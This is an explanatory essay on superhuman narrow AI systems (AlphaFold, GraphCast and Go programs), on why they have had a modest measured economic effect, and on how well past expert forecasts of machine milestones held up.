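CASP provides a better comparison, between AlphaFold and experts who use computers. For much of CASP's history, teams that adjusted computer predictions by hand did better than fully automatic programs. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) found in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* that the automatic programs were catching up. By 2020 many experts added little to the programs' predictions. For the protein from Lupas's laboratory, 12 of the 20 best entries were one public program's prediction, sometimes with small changes. AlphaFold beat the experts and their programs by a wide margin, so it was superhuman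 at predicting structures from sequences, even compared with people using the best tools then available.

Scientists who need a structure can also measure it experimentally, and CASP judges predictions against such measurements. AlphaFold is usually no more accurate than an experiment, but it is far faster. Once it has found the related sequences, it takes about a minute of computing to predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids.

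AlphaFold's prediction can sometimes match or beat an experimental structure, because experimenters also have to interpret their data. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes three proteins from the 2020 test that laboratories had studied by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures proteins in solution. For two of them, AlphaFold's prediction fitted the raw measurements at least as well as the experimenters' own structure did. For the third, a flexible protein, it fitted them less well. This is the most direct evidence that AlphaFold can do better than scientists at determining protein structures, but it comes from only three proteins.

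### Weaknesses, and what AlphaFold 3 added

AlphaFold 2 becomes much less accurate when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, and having more than 100 helps little. This is a problem for proteins that evolve very fast, such as some viral proteins, and for proteins from obscure organisms. It also does badly on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins.

A more basic limit is that AlphaFold normally predicts one shape for each sequence. Many proteins change shape when they bind to something or when conditions in the cell change, and some have long stretches with no fixed shape. Lupas and colleagues concluded that AlphaFold had solved the structure problem for most single proteins, but pointed out that a sequence also determines how the protein folds and moves and what it binds to.

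AlphaFold's predictions can also be wrong where its confidence scores are high. In a study cited by Hill and Stein, Terwilliger and colleagues compared about 100 predicted structures with measured ones and estimated that around 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were significantly out of place.

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, metal ions and small molecules such as drugs. It replaced the old structure module with a method that starts from randomly scattered atoms and gradually moves them into place. CASP's organizers ran AlphaFold 3 as a comparison in their 2024 test, and most of the successful entrants built on some version of AlphaFold. The results below come from *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede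 and colleagues, 2025).

| Task in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | Probably near the limit that experimental error allows |
| Several proteins together | Contact score of about 0.8 out of 1, with room to improve |
| Antibodies attached to their targets | Poor for three of eight |
| RNA | Poor without a similar known structure, and no better than older methods |
| Position of a drug-like molecule on a protein | AlphaFold 3 came within about 1 Å in half the cases |
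| Strength of binding | Weak |
| Molecules with more than one shape | Five partial successes in ten |

AlphaFold 3 beat every entrant at predicting where drug-like molecules sit on proteins, but most of the molecules were variations on known compounds for proteins that drug companies had studied for years. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite research showing that accuracy drops sharply for unfamiliar combinations of protein and molecule.

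A molecule that fits a protein's pocket but binds weakly is useless as a drug. Entrants' rankings of molecules by binding strength had a Kendall's tau of only 0.42, meaning they put about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The entrants did no better when the organizers gave them the measured structures, so even a perfect structure predictor would not have fixed the rankings.

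A lack of data explains some of the other weak results. The Protein Data Bank has far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, and drug companies keep many of their measurements secret. According to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, DeepMind kept the trained AlphaFold 3 network private at first and still decides who may download it for non-commercial research. Several drug companies responded by supporting OpenFold, an open alternative. Inc. Russia reported that five companies trained OpenFold's latest version further on 20,167 of their confidential structures, without showing them to one another. The share of test cases the model predicted very accurately rose from about a third to more than half. Nobody has peer-reviewed that result, and outsiders can't freely test the model.

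CASP remains competitive. At the latest meeting, in Rome in November 2026, a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing center in Tianjin took several first places, as Mao and Yang (2026) reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*. The team's system runs several prediction programs and picks the best of their answers.

### Did scientists stop doing the experiments?

DeepMind put 365,000 predicted structures online in July 2021, including almost every human protein, and expanded the collection to more than 200 million a year later. Hill and Stein used Protein Data Bank records and found almost no change in the number of experiments, although scientists might be expected to do fewer if a free prediction is nearly as good as a $100,000 experiment.

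The analysis covered 61,638 structures that scientists deposited between 2017 and early 2024, leaving out near-duplicates and proteins from the Covid-19 virus. Deposits continued at the same rate, or slightly faster, after AlphaFold 2 was released in July 2021. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so scientists weren't just finishing old projects. Leading journals also kept publishing the results at about the same rate.

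Experimenters also didn't move in large numbers to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. The average confidence score for the proteins they measured fell by only one point, while scores typically vary by more than ten. Hill and Stein note, though, that another economist, Qian, found such a shift within narrow classes of proteins.

Crystallographers started using AlphaFold in their experiments. X-ray data alone don't give a structure, so they usually begin with the structure of a similar protein and adjust it until it fits the data, a method called molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold, somebody had to have measured that similar protein already, and researchers used the method for just under half of the proteins with no measurable similarity to any earlier one. Afterward, that share rose by 21 percentage points. By the end of the period studied, more than half of the molecular-replacement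 projects on proteins without a close measured relative started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% of those on proteins with one.

Hill and Stein suggest two reasons the experiments continued. Experiments may still provide something that predictions don't, such as the shape a protein takes when a particular drug is attached. Or structural biologists may prefer to keep doing the work they trained for, whether or not it is still worth the money. Many have tenure, so nobody can easily make them stop. The steady flow of papers in good journals is some evidence for the first explanation, but editors and reviewers may share the experimenters' preferences.

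### More research on neglected proteins

Hill and Stein also asked whether AlphaFold changed research by people who use protein structures but don't measure them. They took 546,646 proteins from a database in which biologists link each protein to the important papers about it, and removed the papers that reported structures. Only about 8% of the proteins in the database had a measured structure before AlphaFold. Predictions added little for those proteins but gave scientists their first detailed picture of the rest. If AlphaFold changed this research, work on proteins without a measured structure should have grown faster than work on the others once the predictions came out.

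Proteins with measured structures began with 9 to 18 times as many papers each as proteins without them, because scientists had studied the important ones first. Hill and Stein therefore compared growth rates instead of numbers of papers. The figures in this example are made up.

| Proteins | Papers before | Papers after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure already measured | 1,000 | 900 | 0.9 |
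| No measured structure | 100 | 110 | 1.1 |

Research on the second group has risen by 1.1/0.9 - 1, or 22%, relative to the first, but the total number of papers has fallen from 1,100 to 1,010. A relative rise shows that research has changed direction, which can happen without any increase in research overall.

The actual estimates were 16 to 25% on average after the release, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers about several proteins. By 2024 the relative rise had reached 35 to 40%. Before AlphaFold the two groups had grown at similar rates, which makes it more plausible that they would have kept doing so without it. The effect remained when Hill and Stein also counted a protein as solved if someone had measured a fairly similar one, but it shrank to 7 to 17% under the broadest definition.

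Something other than AlphaFold could have drawn scientists to neglected proteins in 2021, so Hill and Stein checked how often papers cited AlphaFold. By 2024 about 2% of all the papers did, and the rate was about 50% higher for papers on proteins without a measured structure. That supports their explanation. However, 2% is a small share for a tool that supposedly redirected so much research, though scientists may often use AlphaFold without citing it.

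The biochemist Andrea Pauli wanted to know how a protein on zebrafish eggs recognizes sperm. AlphaFold's predicted structure for a little-studied sperm protein, Tmem81, led her team to suspect that it joins with two other proteins to connect sperm and egg. The team needed laboratory experiments to confirm this.

### No sign yet of more drug research

Finally, Hill and Stein looked at an early stage of drug discovery, in which chemists test whether small molecules bind to a protein. They counted these tests in ChEMBL, a public database, for the same two groups of proteins, and found no significant shift toward those with newly predicted structures through 2024.

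This is weaker evidence than the findings about basic research. Only 1% of the proteins had any binding tests, so the estimates are very noisy and could hide a real effect. Drug companies also never publish much of this work, so if they were the first to use AlphaFold, the effect might not show up in ChEMBL.

Hill and Stein think that chemists need to know more than a protein's shape before they will work on it. They also need evidence from experiments on cells and animals that the protein plays a part in a disease. Research linking the newly predicted proteins to disease has grown, so drug projects may follow, though Hill and Stein call this speculative. Their study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

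### DeepMind's account of the first five years

DeepMind's more enthusiastic account, *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025), says that more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used the database, and that more than 35,000 papers cite AlphaFold. It also says that finding the 200 million structures in the database by experiment would have taken hundreds of millions of years. Allowing a year or more for each protein gives roughly that figure, but nobody was ever going to measure most of them.

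The user numbers show that scientists find AlphaFold useful, but they don't measure how much more scientists discover because of it. Hassabis and colleagues also cite an Innovation Growth Lab analysis suggesting that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more new experimental structures. That analysis and Hill and Stein's finding that the total barely changed can both be true, because the 40% applies only to people who chose to use AlphaFold. Some of it may reflect who those people are, since Hill and Stein cite research by Yu showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. Users could also have become more productive while others did less. Hill and Stein's total is the better guide to the effect on the field as a whole.

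John Jumper, who led AlphaFold's development and shared a Nobel Prize for it, describes its effect more modestly than his company does. In Science Friday's *How Alphafold Has Changed Biology Research, 5 Years On* (2025), he guessed that it had made structural biology as a whole 5 or 10% faster, which he considered extraordinary given how many scientists work in the field.

### Drugs in trials

Jumper was also cautious about medicine, saying there was progress but "not yet drugs". He estimated that a structure costs about $100,000 and a drug about $1 billion. A free structure therefore saves 0.01% of the cost of a drug, and even a project that needed a hundred would save only 1%. Developers still have to find out whether a molecule dissolves, reaches the right cells and is safe, and then whether it helps patients. AlphaFold 2 had been public for little more than four years when Jumper spoke,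 and he said drugs typically take seven or more.

Some drugs that chemists designed with other AI tools have reached patients. One of the most advanced is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial that *Nature Medicine* published in 2025, 71 patients in China took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air than before, while those who took the placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. That is encouraging, but each of those two groups had fewer than 20 people, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. Insilico had chosen the molecule before DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions, so the trial is little evidence of what AlphaFold can do for medicine.

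### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting has had a similar breakthrough, with results that can be used much sooner. GraphCast, which DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of weather records. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the next six hours, and repeats this with its own predictions until it reaches ten days. This takes less than a minute on one specialized chip, while conventional forecasts need a supercomputer to simulate the physics of the atmosphere. In DeepMind's tests, GraphCast was more accurate than the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90% of 1,380 measures.

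No person could make such a forecast unaided, so, as with proteins, the meaningful comparison is with the best existing system. Unlike a predicted protein structure, a forecast is a finished product that a farmer or an airline can use the same day, and its accuracy is known within ten days. The European Centre began running its own machine-learned model as a regular service in February 2025, less than two years after GraphCast appeared. It kept the physics-based model too, partly because the new one needs it to work out the current state of the atmosphere from scattered observations.

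## Why did superhuman skill at single tasks change the economy so little?

Weather forecasters began using a machine-learning model routinely within two years, while protein scientists kept doing almost as many experiments as they had before AlphaFold. Neither breakthrough has visibly changed national output. Whether the change counts as "little" depends on whether we look at the task's own field, total output or output growth.

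### Small compared with what?

Within a few decades of the first electronic computers, machines had replaced the people employed to do arithmetic all day. Some of those people went to work on the new machines, including the six women who became ENIAC's first programmers after working for the Army as human computers. Bookkeepers and engineers kept their jobs because arithmetic was only part of their work, and engineers began attempting calculations that would have taken a room full of people years.

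The effect looks much smaller compared with total output. The economist Charles Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. The growth rate does not seem to have changed. The American economy has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, through desk calculators, mainframes and the internet.

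Steady growth doesn't prove that machines contributed little, because growth might have slowed without them. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates what would have happened if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines for tasks already automated. At least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. This figure is rough, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how fast businesses automated tasks, a measurement they call "heroic". The result also ranges from 57% to more than 100% depending on one other assumption.

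Automation as a whole therefore probably mattered a great deal, but the effect of any one superhuman machine is hard to find in the national accounts. This has four possible explanations, and each fits some machines better than others.

### Games, prizes and poker winnings

Some of the tasks were worth very little money. Nobody buys chess moves, so an engine that plays them better makes no product cheaper. IBM gained mainly publicity from Deep Blue. A superhuman poker player could win money, but only from other players, so total output would stay the same. This explains Deep Blue, AlphaGo and Libratus well, but not arithmetic, which every business needs, or protein structures, which are expensive to measure.

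People also pay to watch other people play. By 2020 anyone could download a Go program stronger than any professional. Yet that year Shin Jin-seo of South Korea won $920,754 in prize money and Yuta Iyama of Japan won $1,179,456, according to *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021). Chess still has a human world championship, and organizers forbid players to consult engines.

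The value people place on human performance can explain why professional chess survived, but it didn't protect human computers, because their employers wanted the sums and didn't care who did them. Most customers are like those employers, so a preference for human performance explains little about drug development or bridge design.

### How programs changed professional Go

Go programs had a large effect on Go itself. Choi and colleagues studied 750,990 moves, the first 30 from each of 25,033 games played by 1,242 professionals from 2015 to 2019. They used Leela Zero, a free program modeled on AlphaGo Zero, to calculate how much lower the player's chance of winning was after each move than it would have been after the program's preferred move.

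The first public program at least as strong as the best humans came out in February 2017. Before then, professionals lost an average of 2.47 percentage points per move. Afterward they lost 0.756 points less, a drop of about 30%. They also made fewer blunders, and their worst mistake in a typical game was 4 to 7 points smaller.

Professionals might have been improving anyway, so Choi and colleagues checked the earlier trend. Players had been improving only very slightly before the release, and they improved about seventeen times as fast after it. The researchers also compared Chinese and South Korean players with Japanese players, whose country had shown much less interest in AlphaGo. The Chinese and South Korean players improved by 0.230 to 0.315 points more than the Japanese players. This difference probably understates the programs' effect, since Japanese players used them too.

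Players under 28 gained 0.209 to 0.273 points more than older ones. Choi and colleagues suggest that younger players were more open to the programs and better at using them.

The method evaluates players with a program that many of them trained with, so copying the program's habits would count as improvement even if it didn't make them play better. But younger players also became about 3 percentage points more likely to win, which bias in the program's evaluations could not have caused. Some of the improvement may still be memorization. The younger players' extra gain was 0.209 points over the first 30 moves but only 0.053 over the first 180, and the same positions recur often in openings.

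Professional Go players could study AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol from March 2016, but their play improved only when they could run a program themselves. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) suggests that seeing a program's moves may do little for players, while seeing its reasoning helps. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) found that the programs' new ideas led professionals to further new ideas of their own.

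A longer record makes the programs' role less certain. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the fights in different parts of the board depend on one another in professional games since 1980. This dependence grew after AlphaGo, but the rise began around 2008. The paper connects its start with the first programs to use Monte Carlo tree search. Professionals could easily beat those programs and had little reason to learn from them, so something else may have started the trend.

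### One fast step in a slow process

Arithmetic and protein structures are valuable, and customers don't mind if a machine produces them. A better explanation for tasks like these is that each is one step in a longer process, and the other steps become the bottleneck.

Suppose a project takes ten months and a machine takes over a step that used to take one of them. Even if the machine finishes instantly, the project still takes nine months. In general, if the step took a share s of the total time and the machine does it k times as fast, then

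overall speed-up = 1/((1 - s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Here, 1 - s is the time for the work the machine doesn't speed up, and s/k is the time for the step it does. As k grows, s/k shrinks toward zero, and the speed-up approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 - s).

| Share of the work sped up (s) | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
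| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.91 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 9.17 | 91 | 100 |

If a step takes up a tenth of the time a job requires, a machine that does the step ten times as fast as a person provides nearly all the possible benefit. A machine a billion times as fast, as computers are at arithmetic, saves only about another 1% of the job's original time.

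Speeding up one step of a project can save no more than the time that step takes, but slowing it down can delay the project without limit. If a step that takes a tenth of the project's time took 1,000 times as long, the whole project would take about 101 times as long. An engineering firm might therefore gain almost nothing from faster arithmetic and still be unable to survive without computers.

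The formula assumes that the steps follow one another, that the remaining steps take as long as before and that people want the same result. Reorganizing the work can break all three assumptions. Suppose the fast step is the structural calculation for a bridge. Doing the old calculation faster saves a month at most, but using the computer to compare a thousand designs with almost no extra effort may turn up one that takes half as long to build, which shortens steps the computer never performed. A team can also start later steps early, using a quick prediction until the slow measurement is ready.

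AlphaFold seems to have allowed only a little of this so far, mostly in basic research, judging by what Hill and Stein found.

### What infinite intelligence would do for research

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) applies similar reasoning to science, but assumes that a laboratory can reallocate its budget. People account for about two thirds of research spending, and equipment, buildings and materials for the other third. If machines became infinitely good at everything in that third, research would be 1.5 times as fast under Amdahl's law. The laboratory could also spend its whole budget on people, 1.5 times what it spent on them before. Together, these changes would make research 2.25 times as fast (1.5 × 1.5).

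Even that is generous, because AI can't replace a particle accelerator or a building. If AI does only half of the nonhuman tasks, infinite intelligence makes research 1.44 times as fast.

Taking over more of the researchers' own tasks makes a much bigger difference. Machines that were infinitely good at a quarter of the tasks human researchers do now could make research up to 4 times as fast. At 90% of the tasks, the limit is 225 times. Jones therefore finds that, for a tenfold speedup, the range of tasks a machine can do matters more than how well it does a few of them. He expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking.

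These numbers depend on how badly one weak step holds back the rest. Jones uses a value close to the one he and a colleague estimated for the typical field in a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They based those estimates on how people's contributions combine, and machines' contributions may combine differently. Jones also notes that inverting the matrix for one of his own large statistical analyses would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced nearly that fast.

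Faster research in one field then meets a second bottleneck, because the economy depends on many fields, and better solar cells don't speed up nursing. But small changes in growth compound. If living standards grew by 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%, they would be almost 50 times today's level after 150 years instead of about 15 times.

### When machines do nearly everything

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries whose productivity rises quickly tend to shrink as a share of the economy. In farming, for example, machines made food cheap, but people didn't eat proportionally more, so they spent more of their income on services that were harder to improve. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, uses it to explain how machines could take over one task after another without making the economy grow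 faster.

If businesses automate 5% of the remaining tasks every year, machines do 92% of all tasks after 50 years. The same number of workers share the last 8%, so they get far more done on each. Output rises as these scarce tasks become less scarce, which happens at a steady rate. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, growth stabilizes and workers still earn about two thirds of all income, even as the automated share approaches 100%. The result requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress, which they admit is too extreme. Still, it shows that 150 years of steady growth is compatible with machines taking over a great deal of work.

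Automating every task has a different effect from automating almost every task. If machines do every task, they can also build more machines, and no shortage of workers slows them down. In the model, growth then keeps accelerating as technology improves. If machines also do all the research, the equations produce infinite output by a finite date, which is impossible, so the model no longer applies. Amdahl's law has the same pattern, since raising s from 0.9 to 0.99 lifts the ceiling from 10 to 100, and at s = 1 there is no ceiling.

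All of this assumes that doing more of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. Aghion and colleagues show that if tasks can replace one another more easily, growth can explode while people still do some of the work.

Jones and Tonetti quantify this idea for the United States, where software makes up about 2% of output. If bottlenecks are as strong as in Amdahl's law, infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2%. With the stronger bottlenecks they prefer to assume, it would raise output by less than 1%. Even infinite productivity in half of all paid work, which they use to represent cognitive tasks, would raise output by less than a fifth.

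Jones and Tonetti also simulate three futures. If some tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. If machines take over every task by some date, growth explodes. If the share of tasks done by people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, either can happen, depending on the details. When they assume that machines keep improving at their historical rate, all three futures look alike for the next 75 years, so decades of ordinary growth would not show which one was coming.

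### Slow adoption, and the case for faster effects

The remaining explanation is delay. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it and getting people to use those products. They expect the last stage to take decades, because companies have to reorganize, workers have to learn when to trust a system and governments have to write rules. Factories took about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around electric motors. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, similarly argues that new ideas will still face barriers to implementation, no matter how many an AI produces.

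Slow adoption explains some cases better than others. A hospital that wants a program to read X-rays has to decide who checks the results and who is responsible for mistakes. The European weather center could adopt new programs much faster because it already issued forecasts. Go professionals could use a free program without anyone's permission, and their play improved within months, though older players gained less.

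Pocket calculators have been cheap for about half a century, and nobody is still waiting to adopt one, so slow adoption can't be why superhuman arithmetic hasn't made people vastly richer. A bottleneck could be, because it lasts until somebody removes it. AlphaFold has been public only since 2021, so its modest effect on medicine could come from either slow adoption or a bottleneck.

Some people who expect faster effects think economists give both too much weight. In the most extreme case that Jones and Tonetti simulate, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Growth passes 6% by 2030 but doesn't explode until around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. It forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.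 No large economy has grown that fast for long, so this forecast needs much stronger evidence than the record of narrow systems can provide.

Coey (2025) objects in *Beware arguments from cost disease* that total growth can stagnate while AI transforms large parts of the economy and makes people much better off. He thinks the more important question is how much productivity will rise in each industry. Bottlenecks between industries may also be weaker than Jones and Tonetti assume. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) project that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over the next decade. They find that cost disease reduces this gain only slightly if workers and capital can move freely between industries, or if customers readily switch to whatever becomes cheaper.

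Each narrow system left the neighboring steps to people or other machines, so each one mostly corresponds to the top rows of the table, where s is small. People who disagree about whether AI will speed up growth mainly disagree about whether it will soon do enough of those other steps to reach the bottom rows.

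## How well did experts predict when machines would win?

Forecasts about whether AI will soon do most of the steps in a job resemble ones AI researchers have made since the 1950s. Many of those earlier forecasts named a task and a date, so we can now check them. Experts were far too optimistic about chess, as is popularly believed. On Go, the experts quoted most often were too pessimistic, but others came close, so the popular belief that experts were far too pessimistic is only partly right.

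### Chess within ten years

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon gave a speech at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written it with fellow AI pioneer Allen Newell, and it appeared in print as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their further prediction that "in a visible future" machines would handle every kind of problem that people do.

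Some listeners doubted the prediction at the time. One laughed because he "knew too much about chess", according to his recollection in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. He remembered the speech as being in 1956, but Simon (1998) confirmed in an email that it was in 1957.

In 1967, when the ten years were up, the best chess program played like a weak club player. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 30 years later. Simon and Newell had worked on a chess program themselves, but in 1957 there was no record of programs' playing strength from which to estimate a rate of progress.

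Chess programmers had such a record by 1980 but were still too optimistic. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system and built one of the strongest chess machines of its day, recalled a discussion at a computer chess championship around that time. Most participants expected a computer to beat the world champion within about five years.

### Who thought Go would take so long?

The most extreme forecast about Go appeared in a July 1997 *New York Times* article by George Johnson, two months after Kasparov's defeat. The astrophysicist Piet Hut, a fan of the game but not an AI researcher, told Johnson that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", and perhaps longer. Hut was right that a bright beginner could beat the programs of 1997 after a few months of study, but that was weak evidence of how fast the programs would improve.

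In 2014 a *Wired* journalist asked Rémi Coulom when a machine would beat a top Go professional without a handicap. Coulom had introduced Monte Carlo tree search and written Crazy Stone, one of the best Go programs. He answered "I think maybe ten years" and added that he didn't like to make predictions, a caveat that people who quote him usually leave out.

In *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, Bostrom wrote that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at their recent rate of about one grade a year. He noted that a program had reached 6 dan, a very strong amateur grade, by 2012. His figures arguably imply an earlier date. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, equates the highest professional grade with about 9 dan on the amateur scale. At one grade a year, a program at 6 dan in 2012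 would reach that level in 2015. This conversion is rough, because Go servers and national associations grade players differently and the last few grades may be the hardest to gain.

A show of hands in June 2012 was even less accurate. At a celebration of Alan Turing's hundredth birthday, a moderator asked a hall of prominent computer scientists how long machines would take to win at Go, starting at a century and counting down by decades. Only one person raised a hand for less than ten years, which was the right answer. But Thompson had just told the audience about the failed chess predictions and said he expected Go to take a very long time. Many people never raised a hand, and it was unclear whether "ten years" meant about ten years or at most ten.

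When DeepMind announced AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui in January 2016, its paper called this a feat that people had thought was at least a decade away. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, disputed that account two months later. Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on Go and suggested that the pessimistic quotations were cherry-picked. He offered three counterexamples:

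- In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, extended the trend in programs' strength and concluded that they would overtake people in four years.
- In early 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling said five years at most.
- Alex Champandard, a specialist in game AI, reported that experts at a meeting around the same time generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

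The table counts Go as won in March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Using its victory over Ke Jie in May 2017 instead would make Yamashita's error a year larger and the pessimists' errors a year smaller.

| Forecast | Made | Predicted date | Actual date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, chess | 1957, published 1958 | By 1967 | May 1997 | 30 years too early |
| Hut, Go | July 1997 | About 2097 or later | March 2016 | At least 80 years too late |
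| Yamashita, Go | 2011 | 2015 | March 2016 | 1 year too early |
| Coulom, Go | 2014 | About 2024 | March 2016 | 8 years too late |
| Bostrom, Go | 2014 | About 2024, if the trend continued | March 2016 | 8 years too late |
| Bowling, Go | Early 2015 | By 2020 | March 2016 | Within his limit |

Brundage was selective too. He published Bowling's answer and Champandard's report after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, when people had good reason to remember the forecasts that turned out well. Still, they show that AlphaGo did not surprise everyone. Yamashita's forecast deserves the most credit, because he based it on data and named a date.

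### Did experts expect Go in 2027?

People often claim that AI researchers in a survey expected machines to win at Go in 2027, and that AlphaGo therefore arrived more than a decade early. For that survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues emailed 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 responded.

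The respondents answered between May 3 and June 28, 2016, after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol. Grace and colleagues asked them when a program would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. They noted in the question that AlphaGo had probably played about a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had probably played 50,000 in his life.

The published results do not give 2027 either. The combined forecast was 17.6 years, or about the start of 2034. The half of respondents who named years for fixed probabilities, rather than probabilities for fixed years, gave a median of 8.5 years, or about the end of 2024. The question concerns how efficiently a program learns, which AlphaGo's victory did not settle. AlphaGo Zero later needed far less practice than AlphaGo, but still about a hundred times as many games as Lee had played.

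### Poker, Atari and the rest of the 2016 survey

The same researchers forecast when 31 other tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-equipped laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. Between 24 and 52 people answered each question.

| Task | Combined forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | Mid-2019 | Not by early 2023 |
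| Win the World Series of Poker | Start of 2020 | Pluribus, July 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | Mid-2022 | Disputed |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | Late 2024 | 2021 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Early 2025 | March 2020, or not by early 2023 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | Start of 2026 | 2023 |

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed these answers in *Forecasting AI Progress* and got later dates of mid-2021 for poker, two years after Pluribus, and late 2033 for Atari. DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on a standard set of 57 Atari games in March 2020, so the Atari forecast was more than 13 years too late by this calculation and five years off by the original one.

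The difference comes from how the two teams combined the answers. Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and both teams fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's points. Grace and colleagues then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. Zhang and colleagues instead took the median, across respondents, of each of the two numbers that define a curve, which reduces the effect of extreme answers. This choice of method accounts for eight years of the supposed error on Atari.

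Zhang and colleagues count both the Atari and poker tasks as done, but this is also debatable. Agent57 beat the human scores on 57 Atari games, but Atari consoles had hundreds. Pluribus played separate hands of poker, while the World Series of Poker is a series of tournaments.

Zhang and colleagues estimated that the 2016 respondents expected about four of the tasks to be achieved by the start of 2022, with a range of one to seven, and judged that two had been. When they surveyed researchers again in late 2019, the forecast for Atari was 2024. DeepMind announced Agent57 five or six months after that survey, so being close to the event helped only a little.

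### Scoring all 32 tasks

In early 2023, Patrick Levermore of the think tank Rethink Priorities graded the whole list in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. He added up the experts' probabilities to estimate how many tasks should have been done by then. Five tasks at 55%, for example, contribute 2.75 expected successes. The total was about 9. Levermore judged that 10 had been done, but he was unsure about several and gave a range of 7 to 15.

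A forecaster could get the total right and still be wrong about every task, so Levermore also calculated a Brier score. For each task this is

(p - o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average over all the tasks, and lower is better. On a single task, a 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who picks probabilities at random scores about 0.33.

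The experts scored 0.19 in one edition of Levermore's article and 0.21 in another. He also rescored their forecasts as if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, or to come 1.5 times as soon. Both changes made the score worse, in most versions by at least 0.05, so the experts seem to have judged the overall pace about right.

The experts were much worse at judging which tasks would come first. Someone who knew only that machines would manage 10 of the 32 tasks could have given each a 31% chance and scored 0.21, and the experts did about as well. Machines had managed four of the eight tasks that the experts had given at least a 50% chance, compared with six of the other 24.

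This is slightly unfair to the experts because of how Levermore rounded their answers. If they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted their forecast for 2023 as 10%, although they presumably meant something higher. When he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score rose to 0.31, which suggests that the experts knew something about the order in which machines would master them. But he tried only one shuffle, and another might have scored better.

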